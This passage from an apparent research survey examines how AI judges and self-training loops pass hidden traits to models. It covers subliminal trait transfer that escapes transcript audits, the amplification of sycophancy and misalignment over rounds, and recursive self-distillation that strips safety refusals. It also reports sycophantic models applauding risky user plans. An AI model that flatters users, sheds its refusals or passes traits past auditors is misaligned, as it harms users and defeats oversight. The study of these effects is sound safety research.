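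A judge can also favour text from related models. Preference leakage occurs when a judge favours a model that was trained on outputs from the judge or a related model. Such a model may write like the judge, and so benefit from the judge's preference for its own style even if the judge never scores its own text. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text, and found a positive bias in nine of the 12 pairings of a Qwen-based judge with a different Qwen-based model. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites other work which found that judges favoured models from their own family even when grading against a rubric, and that judges favoured models that behave like them.

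In a self-training loop, both responses in a pair usually come from the policy, so the judge can't score one higher because of which model wrote it. It can still score a response higher for features such as length, tone or familiar phrasing, and the policy will learn to produce more of them.

### Changing the judge and watching the policy

The clearest evidence that a judge's preferences cause a policy's behaviour comes from an experiment in which Guo and colleagues varied the judge's instructions. They trained three policies with online DPO in the same set-up, but the judge was told to prefer "helpful" responses for one, "helpful and short" responses for another, and "helpful and very short" responses for the third. The policies' responses averaged about 120, 90 and 40 tokens respectively, so a stronger instruction had a stronger effect. Each policy generated its own training responses,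 so these differences include any effect the instruction had by changing later training data.

The instruction affected human ratings as well as length. Raters scored the three policies at 4.08, 3.72 and 3.26 out of 5, and the model they were all trained from at 3.19. An auditor who noticed only that the policy with the shortest responses was less helpful might look for bad training examples, when the cause was an adjective in the judge's prompt.

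A judge's scores depend on its model as well as its prompt. When Guo and colleagues kept the task fixed and used larger judge models, the resulting policies beat the starting model more often, in 82%, 87% and then 95% of comparisons. Without any request for short answers, online DPO also tended to produce significantly longer responses than the other methods. They note that evaluators often prefer long text. If that explains the longer responses, the preference came from the judge's weights, and an auditor would not find it by reading the instructions.

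An auditor who suspects that a judge favours length can easily check whether the longer response tends to win. The same check would work for a reward that favours creature words, like the one OpenAI found behind a habit in its GPT-5 models. It fails when the judge's trait leaves no recognisable feature in the text.

### Traits in unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described such a case and called it subliminal learning. A teacher model with some trait writes text unrelated to the trait, and a student model trained on that text acquires it. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, note that this happened with number sequences and code, even after filtering.

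Zhao and Zhong (2026) used a typical version of the design in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*. They told the teacher that its favourite colour was, for example, emerald, and asked it for integers between 0 and 99. They checked the format of the replies, removed any that mentioned the trait, and fine-tuned the student on the rest, generally using 10,000 examples. The student never saw the instruction about emerald. They then asked the student for its favourite colour and compared each answer's probability with its value before training.

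The size of the effect varies a lot from trait to trait. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested students trained by the original method, using the open model Qwen 2.5 7B. They asked each student for its favourite animal in 50 differently worded questions. On 96% of the questions, the student of a cat-loving teacher gave "cat" a higher probability than a control model did. The figure was 88% for pandas and 60% for lions, where 50% would mean no effect.

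Researchers have tied the effect to a shared initialisation, meaning that teacher and student start from the same parameters. A short calculation suggests why this matters. Suppose both start from $\theta_0$ and the teacher acquires its trait through a small parameter change $\delta$. For an input $x$, let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's numerical outputs respond to small changes in its parameters, so the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. One small training step that reduces the squared gap between the two sets of outputs changes the student by

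$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\,\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The dot product is never negative, so the student moves in the teacher's direction or not at all, whatever $x$ is about. If the student starts from other parameters, its $J$ is different and the guarantee is gone. The calculation covers a single small step and a trait in the teacher's weights. It does not cover a teacher that gets its trait from an instruction, as in the experiments of Zhao and Zhong, although they too had teacher and student start from the same checkpoint.

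Their study also shows that a student may pick up a different trait from its teacher's. A student of the emerald teacher became more inclined to answer "green", by a larger margin than for "emerald". Zhao and Zhong ran 30 combinations of model, kind of trait, kind of text and training method, with 30 teacher traits in each. In 678 of the 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. In 508 of those, a closely related trait did, such as another colour of similar hue. Related traits tended to rise together early in training, and the effects became more specific later. An investigator who finds an unexplained liking for green would therefore need to look beyond the models that were told to like green.

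### Traits in preference labels

In these experiments the teacher writes the training text. A judge usually doesn't, and a preference label is a much narrower channel, with one bit per pair. Magistrali and colleagues tested whether a trait could pass through it. A neutral student wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A judge, which was another copy of the same model, then read each sequence twice, once under an instruction to love cats and once under a neutral one. The researchers scored a sequence $c$ for prompt $x$ by

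$$\Delta s(c) = \log p_J(c\mid x,\text{cats}) - \log p_J(c\mid x,\text{neutral})$$

A sequence's score is positive when the judge's love of cats makes the sequence more probable. The highest-scoring sequence became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. The neutral student generated every number in the sequences, so only the "chosen" and "rejected" labels could carry the judge's trait.

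After DPO on up to 30,000 such pairs, the student gave "cat" a higher probability than the control model did on 80% of the questions. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses, the figure fell to 2%. For lions, the figures were 96% before the swap and 4% after. For pandas the effect was weak, at 44% and 28%. The swap tests the effect of the labels alone because the responses stay the same, and it reversed the effect for cats and lions.

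The paper also reports a second round, in which the judge labelled new sequences written by the trained students. The traits strengthened for all three animals when the students imitated the chosen sequences, but under DPO the overall effect shrank for all three. The abstract's claim that traits strengthen over rounds therefore does not hold for DPO.

A more realistic judge did much worse at passing on its trait. Magistrali and colleagues asked it to pick the sequence that better matched its "inner preferences" and compared its probabilities for the two possible replies. When the judge was only instructed to love an animal, the student trained on its actual choices usually liked the animal less than the student trained on swapped choices. A judge with the trait trained into its weights did better for lions and pandas, but not for cats.

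Subtracting the neutral score also makes the experiment easier than ordinary training, because it isolates the effect of the love of cats. An ordinary judge's score includes everything else that affects its judgement. Kim and Choi estimate that such a subtraction would remove 96 to 99.6% of the judges' effect in their own design.

### A student that sees only scores

Kim and Choi kept that large common part in the score. They trained two student models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO, using only each student's own outputs and one judge's full score for each output. The judge was the student's own base model, given a preference for one animal through a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) in some experiments and through fine-tuning on 400 examples in others. The student wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.14, under rules that excluded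 animal names. It wrote eight lists for each prompt, and the judge scored each list by its log-likelihood, which measures how probable the text is under the judge model. A list that broke the rules received the lowest score in its group. Training lasted 80 steps, with 256 lists per step.

A student in such a run changes for many reasons that have nothing to do with the judge's animal. Kim and Choi therefore trained students in pairs. Both members of a pair had the same starting weights and the same set of prompts, but one had a judge that liked animal $T$ and the other had a judge that liked animal $E$. The preference margin $B$ is the log-probability of the name of $T$ minus that of the name of $E$, averaged over 40 test items. Write $\Delta B_T$ and $\Delta B_E$ for the change in this margin since the start of training, in the student whose judge likes $T$ and in the one whose judge likes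 $E$. Transfer is half the difference between them:

$$S = \frac{\Delta B_T - \Delta B_E}{2}$$

A single run can make transfer from the judge look stronger than it is. With an elephant-loving judge, Llama students that wrote numbers moved towards elephants by 0.79 on average, which more than doubles the odds of "elephant" against "tiger". With a tiger-loving judge, they moved towards elephants by 0.875. Most of the shift therefore came from something the two runs had in common, and the elephant-loving judge, if anything, slightly weakened it.

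Two students, two ways of giving the judge its trait, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals make 48 combinations, which the paper calls cells. The researchers excluded two cells before any judging because the untrained student broke the rules too often. They tested the other 46 with 8 to 28 pairs of runs each. In 17 cells they established transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate, at which roughly one in twenty reported effects should be a false alarm. An eighteenth narrowly missed that threshold but met the paper's looser 10% criterion. All 18 effects went in the judge's direction, and six of them involved only numbers. Ten of the 18 still met the 10% criterion under a more conservative correction that allowed for dependence between cells.

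The researchers did not detect transfer by this criterion in the remaining 28 cells, but that does not show there was none. The effects they did detect are small. A transfer of 0.035, around the middle of the range, means that the odds of one animal name over the other differ by about 7% between the paired students.

### Four stages from the judge to an answer

Kim and Choi explain why a trait arrives in one cell and fails to in another by dividing its path into four stages. The division follows from an approximation to one training step. Suppose the student writes $n$ lists in that step, and let $a_i$ be the GRPO advantage of list $y_i$, written for prompt $x_i$. The step then changes the preference margin by roughly

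$$\eta\,(a_1k_1+\dots+a_nk_n),\qquad k_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta B$$

The term $k_i$ shows how much making list $y_i$ more probable would also shift the student towards animal $T$. It is the same kind of gradient dot product that TracIn sums for a fixed dataset. At the first step both students in a pair still have the same parameters, so a given list has the same $k_i$ for both. If its advantage is $a_i^{T}$ under one judge and $a_i^{E}$ under the other, the transfer from that step is about

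$$\eta\,(d_1k_1+\dots+d_nk_n),\qquad d_i=\tfrac12\big(a_i^{T}-a_i^{E}\big)$$

**Emission** is whether the animal affects the judge's scores beyond the variation between judges that like the same animal. It did in 45 of the 46 cells. Judges scoring invented words favoured strings that share letters with their animal's name, and judges scoring numbers differed in whether they preferred larger or smaller ones. When the system prompt said to hate an animal instead of love it, the judge's preference for larger or smaller numbers largely stayed the same, so an auditor who read that prompt could easily predict the wrong direction.

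**Absorption** is how far the lists the judge favours are the ones that move this particular student. The paper measures it as the correlation between $d_i$ and $k_i$ across lists. Across 40 animal pairs with prompted judges, some from outside the main 48 cells, absorption at the start correlated with eventual transfer at 0.63. But it is a poor predictor for any one cell. The highest absorption among the 46, at 0.42, was in a cell where the researchers detected no transfer.

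**Transfer**, in the narrower sense of the third stage, is whether the small pushes add up over 80 steps. As the policy trains, it starts to write different lists, and making the same list more probable may now push it the other way. The researchers recorded 102 pairs of runs in detail, and the alignment late in training had the same sign as the final transfer in 51 of them, no better than chance. But when they recalculated the gradients at saved checkpoints and used the actual parameter changes, they recovered the direction of the change in 59 of 60 intervals. An investigator with only the starting model and the scores would therefore struggle to reconstruct the effect.

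**Behaviour** here means whether the shift changes what the student says. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 cells and found a change in two, but neither is statistically significant after correction for the number of cells tested. In one of these, the share of direct answers that chose the warbler over the slug differed by just under one percentage point between the paired students. Another cell had twice the transfer but no change in answers. Kim and Choi explain that training had raised the probability of the animal's name in some forms, but not in the capitalised singular that a direct answer uses.

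### Removing the difference between two judges

To test whether the judge's trait causes the transfer, Kim and Choi scored every list with both judges and trained each student on

$$r = c + \alpha s,\qquad c=\frac{r_{\text{own}}+r_{\text{other}}}{2},\qquad s=\frac{r_{\text{own}}-r_{\text{other}}}{2}$$

With $\alpha=1$, this is the student's normal reward. With $\alpha=0$, both students get the average of the two judges' scores, so the difference between the judges disappears. The researchers tried $\alpha=0$ in two cells with eight pairs of runs each. This removed transfer in both, lowering it by 0.107 in one and 0.084 in the other. The policies still moved as far from their starting points and followed the format as well as before.

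This is good evidence, although the design almost guarantees that transfer vanishes at $\alpha=0$, because two students with the same starting weights and the same reward should not differ on average. The test is still useful because it shows that the original gap came from the reward and not from a flaw in the pairing. The part of the reward that carried the trait made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance, and removing it left the overall course of training nearly unchanged.

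Replacing the eight reward scores in a group with fixed values in the same order made no detectable difference in the two cells, so the ranking alone can transfer a trait. The trait still transferred when the researchers subtracted the score that the student's starting model gave to the same list, so normalising a judge's scores this way can't be relied on to remove it.

### When the judge is a different model

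Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family. They repeated all 46 cells with Qwen judges for Llama students and Llama judges for Qwen students, and none met their criterion. None of 16 tests with judges of 8 billion parameters met it either, and half of those judges belonged to the student's own family. These judges' animal preferences still showed up in their scores nearly as often as before, but they raised the scores of different lists. On the same lists, the animal's effect on an outside judge's scores correlated at 0.12 or less with its effect on the scores of the student's own model.

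So transfer requires the judge and student to match, much as subliminal learning from text requires a shared initialisation. Many online DPO set-ups use a separate, larger judge, so on this evidence they are less exposed. Self-rewarding training always has this match because the model judges its own outputs. However, Kim and Choi kept each judge fixed throughout a run, whereas a self-rewarding policy becomes its own next judge. Their results don't show what happens to a trait in that case.

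There are other reasons not to generalise too far. The students had only 1 to 2 billion parameters. The judges returned the log-likelihood of the text, which is sensitive to very small differences, while a judge in practice normally writes a grade or names a winner. A grade from 1 to 5 would hide many of those differences. Magistrali and colleagues got poor results when their judge chose between labelled responses, which is another reason for caution.

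The traits passed on can be less harmless than a fondness for sloths. Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers and, for comparison, polite, gentle or neutral ones. The students again wrote only invented words or numbers. At the end of training, transfer was established in six of the 12 cells, each of which had 40 pairs of runs. In the strongest case, a Qwen student came to describe itself as harsher than its counterpart did. The choices implied by the students' answer probabilities shifted by at most one percentage point. In two of the six cells, the students shifted away from the judge's preference. For example, the student of the judge that liked rudeness ended up with a weaker preference for rudeness than its counterpart.

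### What an audit of the transcripts would miss

Each run in Kim and Choi used 20,480 lists, and an auditor could read all of them without learning which animal the judge liked. One of the 18 established cells is an exception, because words that suggest an animal appeared during training, but the other 17 still stand. Filtering would not have helped either, because the rules already excluded animal names. The judge passed on the trait through which of eight meaningless lists it scored highest, and an auditor could see that pattern only by comparing its scores with another judge's.

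Averaging a judge's scores would miss what is specific to that judge, because the part common to all judges is so much larger. An auditor can do better by keeping the responses fixed and changing the judge. Kim and Choi suggest a check before training. The starting policy writes a pool of responses, and the judge scores them twice, once instructed to like rudeness and once to like politeness. Comparing the two sets of scores gives emission, and also using the student's gradients gives absorption. Of the 12 cells with rude, harsh or persuasive judges, the three with the weakest alignment showed no transfer at any point. In the other nine, the student first moved in the direction that absorption had indicated, although in some it later reversed.

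The check covers only traits that someone has named in advance, so it cannot find a habit that nobody has thought of. It also shows only whether a trait could pass from this judge to this student. To find out whether the judge has the trait, the auditor must test the judge directly.

Such tests require the exact judge used in training. In one set of experiments, Kim and Choi gave each student eight fine-tuned judges that favoured the same animal and differed only in the random seed of their fine-tuning. Transfer varied between these judges and correlated with absorption at 0.65. In another cell, rewording the sentence that gave the judge its preference removed an effect. A log that records only the judge's name and a summary of its instructions would not show the differences between these judges.

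## How tendencies grow, fade or change over rounds

A judge's preference may shift a policy only slightly in one training run. A self-training loop applies that preference again in every round, to responses from a policy that earlier rounds have changed. The tendency can grow, fade or stay the same, depending on how the loop selects its data and what each round keeps from the one before.

### A slight preference over many rounds

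Suppose a share $p$ of a model's responses contain some verbal habit, such as a favourite metaphor. In each round, the model writes two responses to every prompt and a judge keeps one. If only one of the two has the habit, the judge keeps that one with probability $q$. The next model then shows the habit exactly as often as the kept responses do. Both responses have the habit with probability $p^2$, and exactly one has it with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the new share is

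$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,q = p + p(1-p)(2q-1)$$

If the judge has no preference, $q$ is 0.5 and the share does not change. If the habit starts in 1% of responses and the judge prefers it 60% of the time, the next model has it in 1.2% of responses. The share is about 5.9% after ten rounds, 29% after 20, and more than half after 25. A judge that prefers the habit only 40% of the time would reduce the share from 1% to about 0.1% in ten rounds.

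An auditor who checks the first round would find only weak evidence that the judge favours the habit. Of 5,000 pairs, about 99 differ in the habit, and the judge picks the response with the habit in about 59 of them. Random choice would give 49.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the result is roughly two standard deviations from chance. If the auditor tested 1,000 words that the judge was indifferent to, about 45 would look at least this suspicious by luck. Counting the habit in the kept responses is even less informative, because about 60 contain it where 50 would be normal, and the standard deviation is 7.

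Pooling the rounds can expose a cause that is barely visible in the early rounds but has a large total effect. Over ten rounds, about 2,467 pairs differ in the habit, and the response with the habit is chosen in about 1,480 of them, ten standard deviations above chance. This check only works if the developers kept the pairs and someone thinks to count this particular habit.

In practice, a policy trained with DPO need not reproduce a tendency's share among the kept responses, because DPO pushes the policy away from rejected responses as well as towards chosen ones. The judge's preference can also change between rounds, especially when the policy is also the judge.

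### What a moving reference model carries forward

In iterative DPO, developers usually replace the reference model after each round with the policy just trained. The penalty for departing from the reference then limits how far the model moves in one round, but not how far it moves from the original model over many rounds.

The difference shows up in the ideal solution to a single round. If the judgements in round $t$ amount to a reward $r_t(x,y)$, the best policy under the penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_t(x,y)/\beta}$, a result that DPO is built on. Using each round's solution as the next round's reference gives, after $T$ rounds,

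$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big[r_0(x,y)+r_1(x,y)+\dots+r_{T-1}(x,y)\big]\Big)$$

If the reference stays at $\pi_0$, only the last reward, $r_{T-1}$, appears in the exponent.

Suppose the judge mistakenly gives the habit a bonus of 0.02, but only in the first round. With $\beta = 0.1$, that multiplies the odds of a response with the habit, against an otherwise equal one without it, by $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22. Under a moving reference, the factor stays in every later policy even though no later judgement supports it, whereas the ideal solution under a fixed reference drops it in the next round. If the judge repeats the mistake for ten rounds, the factor grows to $e^{2}$, about 7.4, under a moving reference but stays at 1.22 under a fixed one. Actual training does not fully reach the ideal solution and draws its data from the current policy, so a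 fixed reference would not erase an old mistake completely.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, tested the effect of wrong labels. They trained Llama 3.2-3B for three rounds. After each round, the policy wrote new responses and a separate reward model ranked them into pairs. The researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the pairs. They also tried an alternative reference, a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far, with weights learned from preference data. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which a judge model preferred each policy to the starting model.

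| Labels swapped | Previous policy as reference (rounds 1, 2, 3) | Merged reference (rounds 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2, 62.0, 63.9 | 58.2, 66.1, 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8, 61.5, 59.7 | 56.8, 62.9, 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0, 55.4, 53.2 | 53.0, 57.4, 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6, 50.1, 49.0 | 50.6, 51.3, 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2, 46.7, 42.8 | 49.2, 48.5, 46.4 |

The ordinary loop improves every round with correct labels, but peaks in the second round when 10% of them are swapped. Fu and Xue attribute the later decline to errors that accumulate through the reference. But they added new errors every round, so the decline alone isn't enough to tell how much harm the old ones did. Comparing the two references at the same error rate is more informative. The merged reference ends 8.7 points ahead with 10% of labels swapped and 6.9 points ahead with none swapped, so most of its advantage may have nothing to do with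 bad labels.

A merged reference also makes tracing harder. The weight of a pair in the DPO update depends on the reference, so the effect of a third-round pair depends directly on several earlier policies and on the data used to choose their merging weights.

### When the policy is its own judge

In Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop, the policy grades its own responses, so training the policy also changes the judge. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran a similar loop on Llama 3.1-8B and had an outside model, GPT-4o-mini, score the chosen and rejected responses. Over the rounds, the gap between their scores shrank to about a ninth of its original size, because the policy's responses had improved overall and its worst ones had become more like its best.

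This weakens the training signal. The DPO gradient contains the difference between two terms, one for each response, and the researchers bound that difference by

$$\big\lVert \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big\rVert \le C\,\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses and $C$ depends on the pair. As the representations converge, the update shrinks towards zero, and a habit that depends on those updates might stop growing too. It could also go the other way. When two responses are equally good, a slight fondness for a metaphor may decide comparisons that quality used to decide, which would raise $q$ in the small model. Wang and colleagues did not measure individual habits, so their results don't show which effect is stronger.

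Their remedy restores the contrast between chosen and rejected responses by taking them from different generations of the model. The rejected response comes from the starting model whenever that model's worst response scores lower than the current model's worst. The chosen response can come from a temporary successor, trained one step ahead. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares responses with those of a fixed model, this method had a win rate of 29.44%, compared with 19.69% for ordinary self-rewarding with a similar amount of computation.

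*Why Self-Rewarding Works* asks when such a loop converges if the reward is the log-probability that the policy gives to its own response. The analysis rests on a measure of confidence,

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the response to which the round-$t$ policy gives the highest probability. If that probability is 1% for every prompt, $\kappa_t$ is 100. The paper proves that one update can fail when the starting model is this unsure. In the worst case, the share of prompts on which the new policy gives its favourite response a probability of at most one half is at least about $\sqrt{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|/n}$, where $n$ is the number of training pairs and $|\Pi|$ the number of models that training could produce.

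For $T$ rounds, the paper bounds the share of prompts on which the policy still gives its favourite response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound is

$$\frac{u+v_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}},\qquad u=c^{-1/2},\qquad v_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that any policy in the run gives to its most likely response, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a policy's most likely response and its second most likely. Only the term $v_T$ contains $\kappa_0$. With 5,000 pairs per round and $c = 0.01$, that term falls to about a third of its previous value each round. The paper concludes that the starting model's influence decays exponentially, and presents this as a theoretical safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases.

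That conclusion needs qualifying because the minimum $c$ includes the starting model. This means $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$, so the fading term is never larger than the term that remains. By this bound, the estimate of failure falls by at most half when the starting model's term disappears.

The theorem is also about confidence, and a model can be confident in a bad answer. When the reward is $\log\pi_t$ and the reference is $\pi_t$, the ideal update makes $\pi_{t+1}$ proportional to $\pi_t^{\,1+1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, if the starting model opens 60% of its answers with a cliché and 40% with something plainer, the share of clichés rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. The model becomes more certain, but the starting model's preference determines which opening it favours, so an investigator tracing the cliché would still have to go back to the starting model. A judge that grades responses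 on their merits, as in the loop of Yuan and colleagues, could instead make the plainer openings more common than the clichés.

### Seven traits over repeated rounds

The broadest experiment on whether traits grow in practice comes from Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The researchers gave models one of seven traits by training them on a small set of examples:

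- bliss, a mystical and effusive tone;
- luckiness, a superstitious optimism;
- hopelessness;
- sycophancy;
- misanthropy;
- pessimism about the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia;
- misalignment, which they seeded with risky financial advice.

The resulting seed model produced the data for the next model, and so on. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification if the score was at least 15 points above the seed model's in any round from the fourth on. A habit that grew from 1% to 5.9% of responses, as the one in the small model did, would probably not reach that threshold.

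In the supervised setting, the models answered open-ended questions about personal dilemmas, and each round trained a fresh copy of the initial model on the latest answers. Traits mostly persisted or decayed. Luckiness grew in Qwen3-4B with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per round, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. Bliss stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 answers per round, and in some runs it persisted for 20 rounds without growing.

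The small model predicts much of this. Training on every answer without selection corresponds to $q=0.5$, so any change should come from imperfect copying or from chance. If half of a model's answers show a trait, the share in a sample of 30 will typically be off by about 9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 in a sample of 1,000. A fresh copy trained on the sample then learns this error, which would explain why growth appeared with small samples and disappeared with larger ones.

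Chance explains only part of the amplification. When the researchers repeated runs that had shown amplification, keeping the seed model but changing the later random draws, 43 of 170 amplified again. Hopelessness amplified in 36 of 60 runs and luckiness in none of 20. When they also retrained the seed model, only one of 170 runs amplified, partly because the trait was hard to plant. In the hopelessness runs, the seed model barely showed the trait with 14 seed examples but showed it strongly with 16, so many retrained seed models had hardly any of it to amplify.

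The document setting imitates another route, in which model-written text enters the pretraining data of later models. Each model continued neutral openings such as "Teenager wins national science competition", and the next model trained on the resulting documents. The researchers tested bliss, misalignment and Nvidia pessimism on four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They found amplification in 12 of 270 trials: five for bliss, two for misalignment and five for Nvidia pessimism. In the largest model, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per round but persisted or decayed with 50.

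The results were different with DPO, where the chosen response came from the latest model and the rejected one from the initial model, to represent users who always prefer the newest version. The researchers studied luckiness, bliss, misalignment and misanthropy. When each round continued from the previous round's weights, these traits grew reliably over a wide range of settings, sometimes until they reached an extreme. When each round restarted from the initial model, they grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and stopped growing after the second round.

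| Training | Each round starts from | What happened to the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on chat answers | Initial model | Mostly persisted or decayed |
| Supervised, hopelessness only | Previous model | Much the same as with restarts |
| Supervised, on documents | Initial model | Grew in 12 of 270 trials |
| DPO, latest over initial | Previous model | Grew reliably |
| DPO, latest over initial | Initial model | Mostly did not grow |

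Inherited weights are therefore not enough on their own, but continual DPO also favours the latest model's responses over the initial model's in each round. Suppose 10% of the latest model's responses show a trait, compared with 1% of the initial model's. Among the pairs in which only one response shows the trait, that response is the chosen one 92% of the time. Training can therefore reinforce any difference between the latest model and the first, even if no judge prefers it, and the next round adds to it. The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose often pairs responses in a similar way, so it could carry the same risk, although their tests measured quality and not traits.

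As a tendency grew, the model's writing usually got worse. The amplified lucky model from the supervised setting eventually wrote almost nothing but lucky emojis, and the misaligned document model produced short, repetitive insults. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural deterrent, because a developer would notice that such a model was broken. The deterrent is weaker under continual DPO, where coherence scores stayed fairly high even as sentences became much shorter. It is also weaker for sycophancy, because sycophantic models from the supervised runs fell into stock phrases of praise but stayed fluent. These models applauded users who planned to stop taking medication or max out their credit cards.

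These experiments are small, with single-turn prompts and few training examples. Roe and colleagues also cite earlier work with a different outcome, in which political bias grew when GPT-2, a much older model, was trained repeatedly on political articles it had written.

### A safe model that loses its refusals

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, report a far more dramatic change, in models that began by answering safely. In self-distillation, one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the prompt $x$ together with some extra text $f$, the student sees only the prompt, and training moves the student's probabilities for each token towards the teacher's:

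$$\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\ \longrightarrow\ \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f)$$

The process is recursive because the updated student becomes the next teacher. Each update in the experiments used one prompt and one response. In some runs the teacher wrote the response, and in others the student wrote it and the teacher only supplied the probabilities.

The main experiments used two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Phi-4, and 20 harmful prompts that both models initially refused or answered safely. The extra text was "Excellent", "I like Owls" or, as a control, "Do not help with my request". The researchers then measured how often the models complied with the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark that did not include the training prompts.

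When the teacher wrote the responses, "Excellent" raised compliance from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% in Qwen3. Phi-4 reached 94% after four passes through the 20 prompts, or only 80 updates. When the student wrote the responses, "Excellent" raised compliance to between 47% and 57%, and the remark about owls raised it to 73% in Qwen3. The control text did not raise compliance. The two harmless texts also produced large increases on StrongREJECT, a second benchmark.

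The researchers excluded checkpoints that produced broken text more than 5% of the time, then reported the one with the highest misalignment on held-out questions. The figures are therefore peaks, and the models degenerated with enough further training. The figures are still hard to dismiss, because they are averages over three random seeds and the models kept their scores on tests of mathematics and instruction-following.

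A more realistic version replaced the fixed text with comments from a simulated user, played by another model instructed to be positive and to accept refusals. Compliance in Qwen3 rose from 31% to as much as 64%. At first, the simulated user praised the model for refusing. Because the instructions allowed only positive comments, the user would later have praised unsafe answers too, so in the student-written runs the feedback stopped being harmless once the model had changed.

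The increase in compliance also grew with model size across six Qwen3 models. Compliance fell in the smallest, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and rose by 64 percentage points in the largest, which has 32 billion. The researchers suggest that larger models respond more strongly to text in their prompt, which gives the teacher more to pass on.

Ordinary harmless prompts did not have this effect. The researchers found harmless prompts that did by scoring each candidate on how much an update on it would raise the model's preference for unsafe answers over safe ones. The score is a dot product between a gradient and a parameter change, much like a term in TracIn, and they recalculated it as training went on. Training on teacher-written answers to the selected prompts raised compliance to 83% in Qwen3 and 70% in Phi-4. Training can therefore make a model unsafe even when every prompt is harmless.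 But the selection needed unsafe answers from an already misaligned model, so the result gives little idea of how often such a set of prompts would arise by accident.

### Why these results differ

When Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the teacher frozen, compliance did not rise. Nor did it rise when they fine-tuned the model on the teacher's first set of answers. The original 20 answers therefore cannot explain the unsafe model on their own, and the teacher had to change along with the student for compliance to rise.

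A moving teacher can compound a small shift over rounds. As a rough calculation, suppose the extra text raises the log-odds of a compliant opening by 0.3. A frozen teacher can pass on that shift only once, which raises the probability of such an opening from 1% to about 1.3%. If each new teacher adds the same shift to what the student has already learned, ten repetitions raise it to 17%. The same arithmetic applies to a moving reference model in DPO.

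This can't be the full explanation, because "Excellent" did not increase compliance when the researchers put it in the starting model's prompt. They suspect that it slightly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens, and that the recursion then built on this change. The finding that the trained model diverged from the original mainly at the start of its answers supports this. A refusal is usually clear from its opening words, so a small change there can alter the rest of the answer. Researchers don't yet know which texts have this effect, or why.

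Most of Roe and colleagues' runs lacked two of these conditions. Their supervised training copied the previous model's answers without extra text or selection, so nothing pushed the trait in a consistent direction. They also restarted from the initial weights each round, so a change could survive only if the model learned it again from the new data. The trait did grow under continual DPO, which restored both the consistent push and the inherited weights, so the two papers agree on this point more than their titles suggest.

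The two studies also measured different things. Roe and colleagues planted a trait and tested whether it became stronger, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the loss of behaviour that safety training had added. A model can stop refusing without learning anything new about harmful topics. It may only need to begin its answers differently, which could take much less training than making a planted persona more extreme. Such a small change would also explain why models that lost refusals kept their general performance, while amplified personas often broke down.

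Technical differences may contribute too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues updated all the parameters after every response, whereas Roe and colleagues, in their supervised runs, trained a small set of added parameters on a batch of data from the previous round. Neither group tested the other's trait in its own loop, so it is uncertain how much each difference contributes.

### Measuring drift over rounds

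Drift is any change in a trait over rounds that nobody intended. Developers can miss it if they compare only neighbouring rounds, because the change in each round may be too small to detect without a very large sample. In the small model, the habit rises from 1% to 1.2% in the first round, and detecting that difference at two standard deviations would take about 22,000 responses from each model. Comparing the starting model with the tenth-round model takes only about a hundred from each. The questions and the scoring model should stay the same throughout. If the policy scored itself, its standard could drift along with its behaviour.

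A score for a named trait, like those of Roe and colleagues, is easy to interpret but misses any trait nobody thought to name. General measures cover more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated the divergence between the original and current models' probabilities at each position in an answer, and found that the changes were concentrated at the beginning. This did not show which update was responsible.

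Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose combining several measures into one Goal Drift Index:

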